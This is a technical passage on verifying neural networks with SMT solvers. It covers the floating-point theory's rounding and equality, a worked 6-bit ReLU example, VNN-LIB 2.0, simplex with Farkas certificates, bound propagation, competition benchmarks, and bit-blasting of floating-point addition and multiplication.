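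Fused multiply-add, `fp.fma`, computes a × b + c and rounds only the final result. In the 6-bit format, 1.25 × 1.25 is 1.5625, which rounds to 1.5, so multiplying and then subtracting 1.5 gives 0. The fused operation subtracts 1.5 from the exact 1.5625 and gives 0.0625. Many processors have such an instruction, and a compiler may use it to compute a neuron's weighted sum, which is a sum of products. The formula has to use `fp.fma` exactly where the compiled program does.

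ReLU is the maximum of 0 and v, but the theory's maximum operation, `fp.max`, returns the other operand when one is NaN, so a NaN that reaches the neuron becomes 0. A C program that returns 0 if v < 0 and otherwise returns v would return the NaN, because v < 0 is false. For the operands +0 and −0, the theory allows `fp.max` to return either. Brain and colleagues explain that IEEE 754 also allows either, and that the two floating-point units of some Intel processors give different results. An UNSAT answer therefore holds whichever zero the hardware returns, but a counterexample may depend on a result that the target processor does not produce.

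Conversions connect formats with each other and with integers and real numbers. They allow a formula to describe an accelerator that multiplies in float16 and adds in float32, the case that Murray's error bound does not cover. The formula converts the float16 numbers to float32 before multiplying them. The product of two 11-bit significands has at most 22 bits, so it fits in float32's 24-bit significand, and only the additions round. `fp.to_real` converts a floating-point number to a real one, but the theory does not specify its result for NaN or an infinity. Tinelli and Brain point out that a solver may then use any real number as the result, so a carelessly written formula can have a counterexample that no computer would produce.

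### Two kinds of equality

SMT-LIB has the symbol `=` in every theory, and the floating-point theory adds `fp.eq` for the equality test of IEEE 754. They differ in two cases:

| Operands | `=` | `fp.eq` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | true | true |
| +0 and −0 | false | true |
| NaN and NaN | true | false |

In the logic, `=` must mean identity because any term can be replaced with an equal one. If +0 and −0 were equal, then 1/(+0) and 1/(−0), which are +∞ and −∞, would also be equal. Programs instead use the IEEE equality test, so a formula that describes a program's comparison must use `fp.eq`.

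For the same reason, a formula should define intermediate results with `=`. If it defines a sum s with `fp.eq` and the sum overflows in a way that produces NaN, no value of s satisfies the definition, so the formula excludes that input. If the property fails only at such inputs, the solver would return UNSAT and the user would wrongly conclude that the property holds.

### The neuron as a formula

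Here is the whole query for the neuron in SMT-LIB. The text after each semicolon is a comment.

```
(set-logic QF_FP)                            ; floating-point formulas
(define-sort F6 () (_ FloatingPoint 3 3))    ; F6 is the 6-bit format
(define-fun zero () F6 (_ +zero 3 3))        ; the constant 0
(define-fun one () F6 (fp #b0 #b011 #b00))   ; the constant 1
(define-fun four () F6 (fp #b0 #b101 #b00))  ; the constant 4
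(declare-fun x () F6)                        ; the input
(declare-fun s () F6)                        ; the rounded sum
(declare-fun t () F6)                        ; the rounded difference
(declare-fun y () F6)                        ; the output
(assert (fp.leq zero x))                     ; 0 <= x
(assert (fp.leq x one))                      ; x <= 1
(assert (= s (fp.add RNE x four)))           ; s = x + 4, rounded
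(assert (= t (fp.sub RNE s four)))           ; t = s - 4, rounded
(assert (= y (ite (fp.geq t zero) t zero)))  ; if t >= 0 then t else 0
(assert (not (fp.leq y x)))                  ; "y <= x" fails
(check-sat)
```

The correct answer is SAT, and the solver can return 0.625, 0.75 or 0.875 for x. Other rounding modes change the set of counterexamples. With RTP, the sum is 5 for any x above 0, so the property fails at all 11 inputs strictly between 0 and 1. With RTN or RTZ, the sum stays at 4 until x reaches 1, so the output is never above the input and the query is UNSAT.

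The formula also fixes the order of operations. `fp.add` takes exactly two numbers, so a longer sum has to be a nest of additions. If `half` is the constant 0.5, the two ways of adding 4, 0.5 and 0.5 are different terms with different values:

```
(fp.add RNE (fp.add RNE four half) half)     ; 4
(fp.add RNE four (fp.add RNE half half))     ; 5
```

A solver may not rearrange one term into the other, just as it may not cancel the 4s in the neuron. For a neuron with 784 inputs and a bias, the term contains 784 multiplications and 784 additions in a fixed order, and a proof covers only that order. If the user is unsure which of two orders the software uses, they can put both terms in a single query and have the solver search for inputs on which they differ.

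### From a proposal to three logics

Rümmer and Wahl proposed the first version of the theory at a workshop in 2010. In 2013, Tinelli asked solver developers and users to comment on a revised draft (*new SMT-LIB theory*). The draft replaced the proposal's rational numbers with real numbers, let users write floating-point constants bit by bit, and added conversions to the integer types of C and Java. Tinelli and Brain wrote the next version, then worked on it further with Rümmer and Wahl. In February 2015, Wintersteiger judged that there were enough solvers for a floating-point category in the annual SMT competition (*SMT-COMP 2015, Floating-point category*). Brain, Tinelli, Rümmer and Wahl published a paper with the full mathematical definition the same year. If the paper and the official file disagree, the paper takes precedence.

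In SMT-LIB, a theory supplies symbols and their meaning, while a logic limits the formulas a problem may contain so that solvers can use specialised methods. According to SMT-LIB's *Logics*, the name of a logic is a string of abbreviations. QF stands for "quantifier-free", meaning that formulas contain no "for all" or "there exists". BV stands for bit vectors (strings of bits with integer arithmetic and shifts), and LRA for linear real arithmetic. *Logics* still marks FP (floating point) as "forthcoming" and has no separate entry for any floating-point logic, but its general rule is that an unlisted logic has only the restrictions in its name.

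Three of these logics matter here. The last column shows how many problems SMT-COMP used, according to its *Competition results for the QF_FP logic in the Single Query Track* (2025) and its result pages for QF_BVFP and QF_FPLRA.

| Logic | What a formula may contain | Problems in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| QF_FP | floating-point arithmetic | 275 |
| QF_BVFP | floating-point arithmetic and bit vectors | 527 |
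| QF_FPLRA | floating-point and linear real arithmetic | 55 |

QF_FP is enough for a ReLU network, since a search for a counterexample needs no quantifiers. QF_BVFP is useful for code that manipulates the bits of a number directly, as many implementations of exp do. A formula in QF_FPLRA can express an error exactly. For the 6-bit neuron, such a formula could require `fp.to_real` of y to exceed `fp.to_real` of x by more than 0.3. This is satisfiable, because the difference is 0.375 at x = 0.625, but it would be unsatisfiable with 0.4 instead of 0.3.

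### Other exact descriptions

A solver can also work with real numbers and an explicit rounding function. The neuron then becomes s = round(x + 4) and t = round(s − 4), where + and − are exact. Gappa, a tool that proves bounds on rounding errors, takes this approach, and the SMT solver Alt-Ergo has adopted it. As OCamlPro's *SMT-LIB language* explains, Alt-Ergo doesn't support the floating-point theory, but its function `ae.round` takes a precision, a limit on the exponent, a rounding mode and a real number, and returns a real number.

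A rounding function makes some proofs very short, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers and doesn't change numbers that the format can store. If x is at most 1, then x + 4 is at most 5, so s is at most round(5) = 5. Then s − 4 is at most 1, so t is at most round(1) = 1. This proves that the neuron never outputs more than 1, which could not be proved with the standard error model. But a real-valued function can't return NaN, an infinity or a negative zero, so the user has to rule out overflow separately. Another disadvantage is that a solver working from general facts about rounding may find neither a proof nor a counterexample.

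Why3, a platform for program verification, has a library that is more like the SMT-LIB theory. It has the same two format parameters, and its operations take a rounding mode. The library describes the numbers with axioms, so it can also be used with provers without built-in floating-point arithmetic.

Proof assistants such as Rocq (formerly Coq) also work from axioms and definitions, but a person usually guides the proof. Brain and colleagues trace the formalisation of IEEE 754 to 1989 work on the T800 Transputer, a microprocessor whose arithmetic algorithms were checked by hand. Chip makers later turned to machine-checked proofs because of a fault in the division unit of Intel's first Pentium and the cost of the recall. Intel used the proof assistant HOL Light, and AMD used ACL2.

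Flocq, a floating-point library for the Coq proof assistant, belongs to this tradition. In a proof assistant, one can prove a theorem, such as the error bound for a weighted sum, for sums of any length and for every precision. A formula in QF_FP has a fixed format and a fixed number of operations, so it covers only one case of such a theorem. But a solver needs no human guidance and can produce a counterexample. According to Brain and colleagues, the main advantages of building the symbols' meaning into the solver are these counterexamples and the speed of specialised procedures.

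Bit vectors can describe the same arithmetic at a lower level. A 6-bit number becomes a string of six bits, and an addition becomes a series of steps: compare the exponents, shift one significand, add, shift the result back into position and round. Many SMT solvers translate floating-point formulas into this form internally. Writing bit-vector formulas by hand is laborious and error-prone, but they can describe any format the hardware uses, not just those in IEEE 754.

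Quantized networks often use fixed-point numbers, which have their own SMT theory. A fixed-point number is an integer multiplied by a constant such as 1/4, so neighbouring values are evenly spaced. If six bits hold an integer from −32 to 31 and the constant is 1/4, the format covers −8 to 7.75 in steps of 0.25. In this format, both operations in the neuron are exact, so y equals x and the property that failed in the 6-bit floating-point format is true. Fixed-point addition doesn't round, so the order of additions doesn't matter unless a partial sum overflows. Multiplication still needs rounding, and the formula has to specify whether an overflow wraps around or stops at the largest value.

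### What is missing for neural networks

The SMT-LIB theory has no exponential function, logarithm or tanh. SoftSign is no problem, because it needs only an absolute value, an addition and a division:

```
(fp.div RNE x (fp.add RNE one (fp.abs x)))
```

A network with tanh, or with the S-shaped sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−x)), has no such direct translation. The user can encode the library function's source code, which produces a large formula and a proof for that library only. Alternatively, the formula can allow any result within a known distance of the true value. A proof then covers every library that meets this accuracy, but a counterexample may be spurious. For softmax, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, users usually state the property about the scores instead. This makes no difference over the reals, because softmax preserves the scores' order. In floating-point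 arithmetic, different scores can round to the same probability, so the class with the largest score may tie with another for the largest probability.

The logic can express a sum in any order, but the user has to know which order to write. C code for a network writes out the individual additions, but networks often come as files in ONNX, a common exchange format that describes a network as a graph of operations. A node for matrix multiplication identifies the two matrices without listing the additions, so any translation of the file into QF_FP has to choose an order.

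Some 8-bit formats don't fit the theory because they depart from IEEE 754. One is E4M3, which has 4 exponent bits and 3 stored significand bits. The corresponding SMT-LIB sort, `(_ FloatingPoint 4 4)`, reserves the highest exponent for infinities and NaN, so its largest finite number is 240. E4M3 has no infinities and uses almost all of the highest exponent for ordinary numbers, so its largest finite number is 448. If a formula used the SMT-LIB sort for an E4M3 network, it would turn a result of 300 into +∞, although the hardware can store the neighbouring values 288 and 320. Bit vectors can describe E4M3 correctly. The other common 8-bit format, E5M2, follows the IEEE pattern and corresponds to `(_ FloatingPoint 5 3)`.

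Murray also observed TensorFlow replacing subnormal results with zero. This is easier to encode because the theory has a test for subnormal numbers, `fp.isSubnormal`. A formula can apply the test after every operation and substitute zero where necessary, which makes the formula longer but requires no new symbols.

### VNN-LIB 2.0

An SMT-LIB file contains the entire problem, including every weight. Tools made for neural networks generally use VNN-LIB instead, in which the query describes only the inputs and outputs, while the network stays in its ONNX file. The advantage is that the solver reads the same file that runs in deployment, but the meaning of the query then depends on the meaning of that file.

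In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, users could not specify whether the numbers were reals or floating-point numbers. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced its successor in December 2025, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, presented the theory behind it the following May. Every input and output now has an element type, such as float32, float64 or int32. After a line with the version number, a query about a float32 version of the neuron could read:

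```
(declare-network neuron
  (declare-input X float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] X[0]))
```

The `[1]` means that the input and output are each a single number. The neuron's arithmetic doesn't appear, because it is in the ONNX file.

Roy and colleagues had to define what such a query means even though ONNX changes from version to version and has no formal definition of what its operations compute. They use a "network theory", which lists what a model format must supply before a query has a meaning. The list includes the set of values of each element type, the mathematical function that a model computes, and the meaning of addition, multiplication and comparison. VNN-LIB defines everything else in terms of these items. When ONNX changes, someone has to write a new network theory, but VNN-LIB can stay the same. The solver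 reads the version from the model file. Roy and colleagues formalised the standard in the proof assistant Agda to check that its parts are consistent.

VNN-LIB has no conversions between types like those in SMT-LIB, so a query can't compare a float16 number with a float32 number. The network theory also determines which constants belong to a type. For example, float32 can store 0.5 exactly but not 0.1, so a float32 query that sets ε to 0.1 is legal only if the network theory allows 0.1 as a constant.

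The published grammar has "and" and "or" but no "not". The condition `(> Y[0] X[0])` misses any input for which the output is NaN, and the user can't write "not (y ≤ x)", which would include those inputs. If the network theory adopts IEEE comparisons, the user can add `(!= Y[0] Y[0])` with "or", since NaN is the only value that differs from itself. The neuron can't produce NaN for inputs between 0 and 1, but a large network might.

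Roy and colleagues added a `real` type because they did not want to exclude the many solvers that reason over the real numbers. A query that uses it must use it for all inputs and outputs. A user who chooses `real` allows the solver to reason about the real-valued network and accepts that the result may be unsound for the network that actually runs. For the neuron, replacing `float32` with `real` changes the correct answer from SAT to UNSAT, even though the ONNX file is the same.

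The type float32 removes the ambiguity only to the extent that the network theory defines the operations. For this neuron, with one addition and one subtraction, the IEEE rules are enough. For a layer that adds hundreds of products, the theory would have to specify either the order of the additions or which results it allows. An ONNX working group formed in 2024 is developing a formal definition for a part of the format intended for safety-related uses, but it had not announced a release date when Roy and colleagues wrote their paper.

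## How linear real arithmetic is decided

Linear real arithmetic is the logic of Boolean combinations of linear inequalities over real variables. It can express any ReLU network with fixed weights, because weighted sums are linear and each ReLU is a choice between two linear cases. When a query's variables have type `real`, a solver can treat the neuron's s = x + 4 as an ordinary equation and rearrange it. Researchers use the methods for this logic as the baseline for floating-point solvers.

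### The simplex method in an SMT solver

In the DPLL(T) architecture, the theory solver decides whether a list of linear equations and inequalities has a common solution. SMT solvers generally do this with the simplex method, which comes from optimisation. Dutertre and de Moura adapted it in 2006 to SMT solving, where the list changes constantly as the SAT solver tries different cases. *On using floating-point computations to help an exact linear arithmetic decision procedure* (Monniaux, 2018) describes the version on which the SMT solvers Yices and Z3 are based.

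The solver first separates the linear expressions from their limits. It gives each expression a name and turns the constant into a bound on that name. For the neuron's active case, in which t ≥ 0 and y = t, the result is:

| Row | Bound | Original statement |
|---|---|---|
| a = s − x | a = 4 | s = x + 4 |
| b = s − t | b = 4 | t = s − 4 |
| c = y − t | c = 0 | y = t |
| d = y − x | d > 0 | y > x |

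The variables x and t also have bounds, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and t ≥ 0. The four rows form the tableau. The variables on the left are called basic and those on the right nonbasic. The solver keeps a current value for every variable, holding the nonbasic ones within their bounds and calculating the basic ones from the rows. If the basic values are also within their bounds, the solver has found a solution.

If a basic variable is out of bounds, the simplex method searches its row for a nonbasic variable that can move in the direction needed to correct it. It then swaps the two by solving the row for the nonbasic variable and substituting the result into all the other rows, a step called pivoting. This substitution is the slowest part of the method. The rewritten rows have the same solutions as the original ones.

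Strict inequalities need one addition. The solver replaces d > 0 with d ≥ ε, where ε is an infinitesimal, a quantity above zero but below every positive rational number. It stores each value as a pair of rationals, p + qε. Starting with x, s, t and y at zero, the run goes as follows:

| | x | s | t | y | a | b | c | d | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a is too low: swap a and s |
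| Pivot 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | d is too low: swap d and y |
| Pivot 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | ε | 4 | 4 | ε | ε | c is too high: swap c and t |
| Pivot 3 | 0 | 4 | ε | ε | 4 | 4 − ε | 0 | ε | b is too low: no swap possible |

After the third pivot, the row for b is b = a + c − d. To raise b, the solver would have to raise a or c, which are at their upper bounds, or lower d, which is at its lower bound. Given this row, a ≤ 4, c ≤ 0, d > 0 and b ≥ 4 can't all hold, so the list has no solution. The solver returns only the statements behind these four bounds as its explanation, because the conflict doesn't involve the bounds on x and t. A short explanation is valuable because it rules out every case that contains those statements.

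The method always terminates if the solver chooses its pivots suitably, for example by always taking the lowest-numbered eligible variable. Although the values are real numbers, the state of the search depends only on which variables are basic and which bound each nonbasic variable is at, so there are finitely many states. Monniaux notes that the method can take exponentially many steps in the worst case but usually performs well.

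### Farkas certificates

Anyone can check the conflict by addition. In the original variables, the four bounds are:

- s − x ≤ 4
- t − s ≤ −4
- y − t ≤ 0
- x − y < 0

All the variables cancel in the sum, which leaves 0 < 0. A Farkas certificate is a list of non-negative multipliers, one for each inequality, that make the inequalities add up to a contradiction like this one. The multipliers can't be negative because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. In the sum above, every multiplier is 1. For the inequalities x − 2y ≤ 1, y − 3z ≤ 1 and x − 6z ≥ 4, which Monniaux uses to illustrate the tableau, the multipliers are 1, 2 and 1. Doubling the second inequality and writing the third as −x + 6z ≤ −4 makes the sum 0 ≤ −1.

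By Farkas' lemma, every list of linear inequalities without a real solution has such a certificate. Simplex produces it with little extra computation, since the multipliers follow from the coefficients in the row where the search got stuck.

The neuron's inactive case, in which t < 0 and y = 0, needs its own certificate:

- −x ≤ 0
- x − s ≤ −4
- s − t ≤ 4
- t < 0

These also add up to 0 < 0, so the whole proof that y is at most x over the reals consists of eight inequalities. The second certificate doesn't involve y. It shows that the ReLU is never inactive for x between 0 and 1, so a solver could reuse it for any other property of the neuron over the same inputs.

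In the 6-bit format, only one of the first certificate's four lines fails. At x = 0.625, the rounded sum s is 5, so s − x is 4.375, which is more than 4.

### Postponing case splits

Verifying a network requires a certificate for every combination of ReLU cases that the solver rules out separately. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) describes how two verifiers from 2017, Planet and Reluplex, try to limit the number of certificates by moving the ReLUs into the theory solver and splitting them only when necessary.

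Reluplex treats the input v and the output y of a ReLU as separate variables and first runs simplex on the linear statements alone. If simplex finds a solution, Reluplex checks whether y equals max(0, v). If it doesn't, Reluplex changes v or y so that the equation holds, and simplex repairs any bounds that this change violates. Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only after correcting it too many times. In a large network, the search can end without splitting most ReLUs.

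Reluplex can't settle this neuron by corrections alone, because whenever it makes y agree with the ReLU, y is no longer above x, and raising y again breaks the ReLU. Bounds can show which case of the ReLU applies. Here x is between 0 and 1, so t is too, and the ReLU is always active. Such a ReLU is called stable, and a verifier can replace it with the equation y = t. Only unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can have either sign, may need splitting.

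Duong and colleagues argue that moving the splits into the theory solver also has a drawback, because the SAT solver can no longer learn general rules from failed cases. Their verifier, NeuralSAT, gives each ReLU a true-or-false variable for whether it is active and learns rules about these variables. With this learning and occasional restarts of the search, it solved 53% more problems on one difficult benchmark.

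### The triangle relaxation and bound propagation

A verifier can also avoid a split by describing an unstable ReLU less precisely. If its input v lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the output y satisfies three linear inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ v
- y ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of y against v, the inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU itself is the two lower sides, and the rest of the triangle is over-approximation. The inequalities contain no "or". If the query has no solution with triangles in place of the ReLUs, it has none with the ReLUs either, so the property holds over the reals. If it does have a solution, that solution may use points in a triangle that are not on the ReLU, which the network cannot produce.

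A small network from Duong and colleagues shows how much this can achieve. Its inputs are x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [−2, 2], and it computes

p = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1),
q = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),
z = −p + q − 1.

The property to prove is z ≤ 0. The input of p lies in [−0.5, 2.5] and that of q in [−4, 2], so both ReLUs are unstable. Simple interval bounds give p ≥ 0 and q ≤ 2, and therefore z ≤ 1, which is too weak to prove the property.

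The upper side of q's triangle gives q ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 3)/3. For p, the two lower sides can be mixed in any proportion: p is at least α(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1) for every α from 0 to 1. Substituting both into z gives

z ≤ (1/3 + α/2)x₁ + (1/3 − α/2)x₂ − α.

The largest value of the right-hand side is 1 for α = 0 and 1/6 for α = 1. For α = 2/3, x₂ disappears and z ≤ (2/3)x₁ − 2/3, which is at most 0. This proves the property without splitting. This bound is also a Farkas certificate in another form, with 1/3 and 2/3 as the multipliers of p's two lower sides.

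Linear bound propagation does this substitution layer by layer, from the output back to the inputs. It uses only matrix operations, which graphics processors perform very quickly, and does not need simplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning tool, αβ-CROWN, uses this method and improves the values of α by gradient ascent, a step-by-step numerical search. Because the bounds are functions of the inputs, they also capture how y and x move together in the one-input neuron, so they can be used to prove y ≤ x, which plain intervals cannot.

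If the bounds are still too weak, verifiers use branch and bound. They split an input range in two, or split one ReLU into its active and inactive cases, and calculate new bounds for each part. A part is finished once its bounds prove the property there.

Duong and colleagues work through their example in this way, starting from the weak bound z ≤ 1. With q inactive, z is at most −1, so any counterexample must have q active. This requires x₁ + x₂ > 1, which raises the lower limit on the input of p to 0.5, so p is active too. Then z equals 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5, and this completes the proof without the verifier having to try all four combinations of cases.

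### How large the networks are

The 2026 competition used 553 networks and 3,618 queries. Some of its benchmarks are:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values that can vary | Time limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s |
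| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min on average |

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu family of networks. Their runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

Verifiers can prove at least the easier properties of networks with millions of parameters. The CIFAR-100 benchmark is evidence of this, because it excludes images that basic CROWN could already verify without splitting. A network's inclusion in the competition is weaker evidence, since the tools may not be able to answer every query about it. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some VGGNet-16 queries change only one pixel, whereas the transformer benchmark had to use networks reduced to two or three layers to make verification feasible.

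Ladner and colleagues also report results for six image classifiers whose developers had used certified training, which makes a network easier to verify. On 10,000 queries per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, αβ-CROWN ran out of time on 4.99% overall, with rates ranging from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks. This performance doesn't carry over to ordinarily trained networks. Certified training also lowers accuracy. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were right on about 84% to 85% of unaltered images when trained to withstand small changes, but only about 57% when trained to withstand larger ones.

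### General solvers on networks

Much of this success comes from methods designed for neural networks, not from real arithmetic itself. General SMT solvers, which have simplex but no special treatment of ReLU, do far worse. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2019) cites a 2012 study by Pulina and Tacchella in which such solvers handled no more than about 20 hidden neurons when the whole network was a single formula.

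The solvers have improved since then, but not by orders of magnitude. In *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023) tested MathSAT, cvc5, Z3 and Yices2 on networks that predict the temperatures and torque of an electric motor. They wrote each ReLU as a plain if-then-else expression, used the solvers' default settings and allowed an hour per query. The ReLU networks had one or two hidden layers and 16 to 64 hidden neurons in total.

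Each solver answered at least 26 of the 30 ReLU queries, and the best answered 29. All four timed out on a query about a network with layers of 32 and 16 neurons, which has 848 weights. Queries that allowed larger changes to the input were generally harder. Plain encodings thus work for very small networks, but even ACAS Xu is about 15 times as large as the 848-weight network.

If a general floating-point solver is slower than αβ-CROWN on the same network, the gap is due both to modelling rounding exactly and to lacking network-specific methods. Comparing the floating-point solver with a general solver for real arithmetic comes closer to isolating the slowdown from rounding.

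### Rational numbers and rounded ones

Unlike the fast verifiers, SMT solvers run simplex on exact fractions, so their answers contain no rounding errors. Monniaux explains that this works well when each inequality involves few variables and small coefficients, as is typical in program verification, but is slow when the inequalities are dense. A fully connected layer produces dense inequalities because every neuron depends on all the outputs of the previous layer. Each pivot multiplies and divides coefficients, and the fractions grow. If the coefficients start as 24-bit integers, about the precision of float32 weights, the numerators and denominators can exceed 2,000 bits after 100 pivots.

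Monniaux's remedy is to run a floating-point simplex program first. Its solution is usually slightly wrong, so the method keeps only the final division into basic and nonbasic variables and the bound each nonbasic variable is set to. An exact solver pivots directly to that state and continues from there. If the state is a poor starting point, the exact solver must do more work, but its answer is still correct. On 5,736 unsatisfiable lists of inequalities from verification problems, the exact solver needed no further pivots in 77% of cases.

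αβ-CROWN calculates in float32 or float64 throughout, apart from some queries that it passes to Gurobi. The proof with α = 2/3 shows what can go wrong. Neither format can store 2/3, and with the nearest float32 number the exact upper bound on z is about 0.00000001 instead of 0. A verifier that rounds safely would have to split a ReLU or try another α, while one that ignores its own rounding might arrive at 0 and declare the property proven.

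The competition also judges counterexamples in floating-point arithmetic. Under the 2026 rules, the organisers run each submitted input through ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and check the output against the query with no tolerance. A confirmed counterexample makes every UNSAT answer to that query incorrect. Each incorrect answer loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10. If the competition included the neuron y = ReLU((x + 4) − 4) in float32, a verifier with a correct proof over the reals would lose 150 points as soon as another tool submitted an input at which rounding makes y greater than x.

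## Turning floating-point formulas into Boolean circuits

Because of rounding, a solver can't rearrange the neuron's s = x + 4 into x = s − 4, so most floating-point solvers do little algebra. Instead, they turn the formula into Boolean circuits and use a SAT solver to search for a solution, a method called bit-blasting. *Accelerating Floating-Point Satisfiability Solving via Gradient Normalization* (2026) describes bit-blasting as the main method of Z3, cvc5 and MathSAT, and *parSAT* (2025) also lists Bitwuzla, currently the strongest of these solvers in competitions.

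### An addition, stage by stage

The circuits resemble those in a processor's floating-point unit. Brain, Schanda and Sun (2019), in *Building Better Bit-Blasting for Floating-Point Problems*, divide the classical design into four stages: unpack, operate, round and pack. For an addition, the second stage has several parts. This is how the circuit computes x + 4 in the 6-bit format when x is 0.75:

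| Step | What the circuit does | Result for 0.75 + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpack | splits each number into sign, exponent and significand, and adds the hidden bit | 1.10 × 2^−1 and 1.00 × 2² |
| Compare exponents | finds the larger exponent and the difference | 2, with a difference of 3 |
| Shift | moves the smaller number's significand right by the difference | 1.10 becomes 0.00110 |
| Add | adds the significands | 1.00110 |
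| Normalise | moves the leading 1 to just before the point | already there |
| Round | shortens the significand to three bits | 1.01 |
| Pack | joins the three parts | 0 101 01, which is 5 |
| Special values | replaces the result if an operand or the result requires it | no change |

During the addition, each significand has three extra bits at the end. If the shift pushes a 1 off the end, the circuit sets the last extra bit to 1 so that the rounding step can account for the lost 1.

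To round a result, the circuit uses the last bit it will keep (L), the first bit after it (the guard bit, G), and a bit that is 1 if any later bit is 1 (the sticky bit, T). Under the default rounding mode, it adds 1 to the last kept bit if G is 1 and at least one of T and L is 1. Checking this condition takes one OR gate and one AND gate. At x = 0.75, the sum 1.00110 has L = 0, G = 1 and T = 1, so it rounds up to 5. At x = 0.5, the sum 1.00100 has G = 1 but L = T = 0, so it rounds down to 4.

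The circuit has to work for every x, so it contains the wiring for every possible shift, whereas a program that adds two known numbers shifts once, by a known amount. The wiring usually has one layer of switches for each bit of the exponent difference. The first layer shifts by 1 place or not at all, the second by 2 or not at all, the third by 4, and so on.

The neuron's second operation, s − 4, shows why the circuit needs a normalising step. When s = 5, subtracting the significands gives 1.01 − 1.00 = 0.01, so the circuit must find the leading 1, shift it left by two places and lower the exponent from 2 to 0, which gives the result 1. The circuit has to allow for such cancellation in every addition, even though it is rare in ordinary computation.

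The circuit handles special values without splitting them into separate cases. It marks special operands when it unpacks them, does the ordinary arithmetic regardless, and then uses the marks to choose between the computed result and a fixed pattern such as infinity. Treating the cases separately would be computationally demanding. Brain and colleagues count 125 combinations for a single addition, given five kinds of number for each operand and five rounding modes.

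### Multiplication

To multiply two numbers, the circuit multiplies the significands and adds the exponents. No shift is necessary beforehand. For normal numbers, the product of the significands is at least 1 and less than 4, so normalising takes at most one shift to the right. Rounding and packing work as before. For 1.25 × 1.25, the significands are both 101:

```
      101
    × 101
    -----
      101
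     000
    101
    -----
    11001
```

With the point in place, this is 1.1001. The guard bit is 0, so the result is 1.10, or 1.5.

Each bit in the three middle rows is the "and" of one bit from each factor. A multiplication produces 3 × 3 = 9 of these partial-product bits in the 6-bit format and 24 × 24 = 576 in float32. The circuit must then add the rows, 24 of them in float32.

Brillout, Kroening and Wahl (2009), in *Abstraction techniques for Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give sizes for the circuits in CBMC, a software verifier for C programs and one of the first tools to bit-blast floating-point arithmetic. Their slides do not state the unit, so the numbers are useful mainly for comparing the parts:

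| Part of the circuit | 5 stored bits | 23 stored bits (float32) | 52 stored bits (float64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: compare and shift | 295 | 687 | 1,404 |
| Addition: add | 168 | 420 | 826 |
| Addition: round | 572 | 1,447 | 2,923 |
| **Addition, total** | 1,035 | 2,554 | 5,153 |
| Multiplication: significands | 280 | 3,898 | 19,268 |
| Multiplication: exponents | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Multiplication: round | 674 | 2,258 | 5,742 |
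| **Multiplication, total** | 1,048 | 6,250 | 25,104 |

(The slides print 6,550 as the float32 total for multiplication, but the parts add up to 6,250.)

Rounding takes up more than half of every adder. From float32 to float64, the adder doubles in size, while the part of a multiplier that multiplies the significands grows fivefold. A multiplier grows with the square of the format's width, so the description in *An efficient constraint based framework for handling floating point SMT problems* (Zitoun, Michel and colleagues, 2020) of formula size as proportional to width is about right only for addition. Circuit diagrams in *Tackling Scalability Issues in Bit-Vector Reasoning* (Niemetz, 2024) show the same growth for integer multipliers, which have 6 "and" gates for 2-bit numbers, 198 for 8-bit numbers and 902 for 16-bit numbers. These circuits leave out the upper half of the product, which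 a floating-point multiplier needs.

### A layer of 64 neurons

A fully connected layer with 64 inputs and 64 neurons has 4,096 weights, each used in one multiplication. If each float32 multiplication has 576 partial-product bits, the layer has 2,359,296 partial-product bits in total.

In verification, the count is lower because the weights are constants, so the partial products need no "and" gates. Each 1 bit in a weight's significand produces a row that copies the input's significand, while each 0 bit produces a row of zeros, which the circuit can leave out. The leading bit of a normal weight's significand is always 1. If the other 23 are 0 and 1 equally often, an average of 12.5 rows remain, or 300 bits per product and 1,228,800 for the layer. A weight that is a power of two leaves only one row, and a weight rounded to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with an 8-bit significand, leaves at most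 eight.

The formula for the layer shrinks by less than half, because each product still has to be rounded and added to a running sum whose value is unknown. By CBMC's figures, each weight accounts for 6,250 units of multiplication and 2,554 of addition, or 8,804 in total. Halving the part that multiplies the significands saves 1,949 of these units, or 22%, which would reduce the layer from about 36 million units to 28 million. This estimate is rough because a known weight also simplifies the special cases and the exponent arithmetic.

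A ReLU needs far fewer gates than a weighted sum. Except when the input is NaN or negative zero, each output bit is the corresponding input bit AND the negated sign bit, which takes 31 gates per neuron in float32. In linear real arithmetic, the layer's weighted sums are just 64 equations, and the ReLUs cause the case splits. After bit-blasting, the sums produce nearly the whole formula, though the SAT solver may still have to try both signs of a ReLU's input.

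### From gates to clauses

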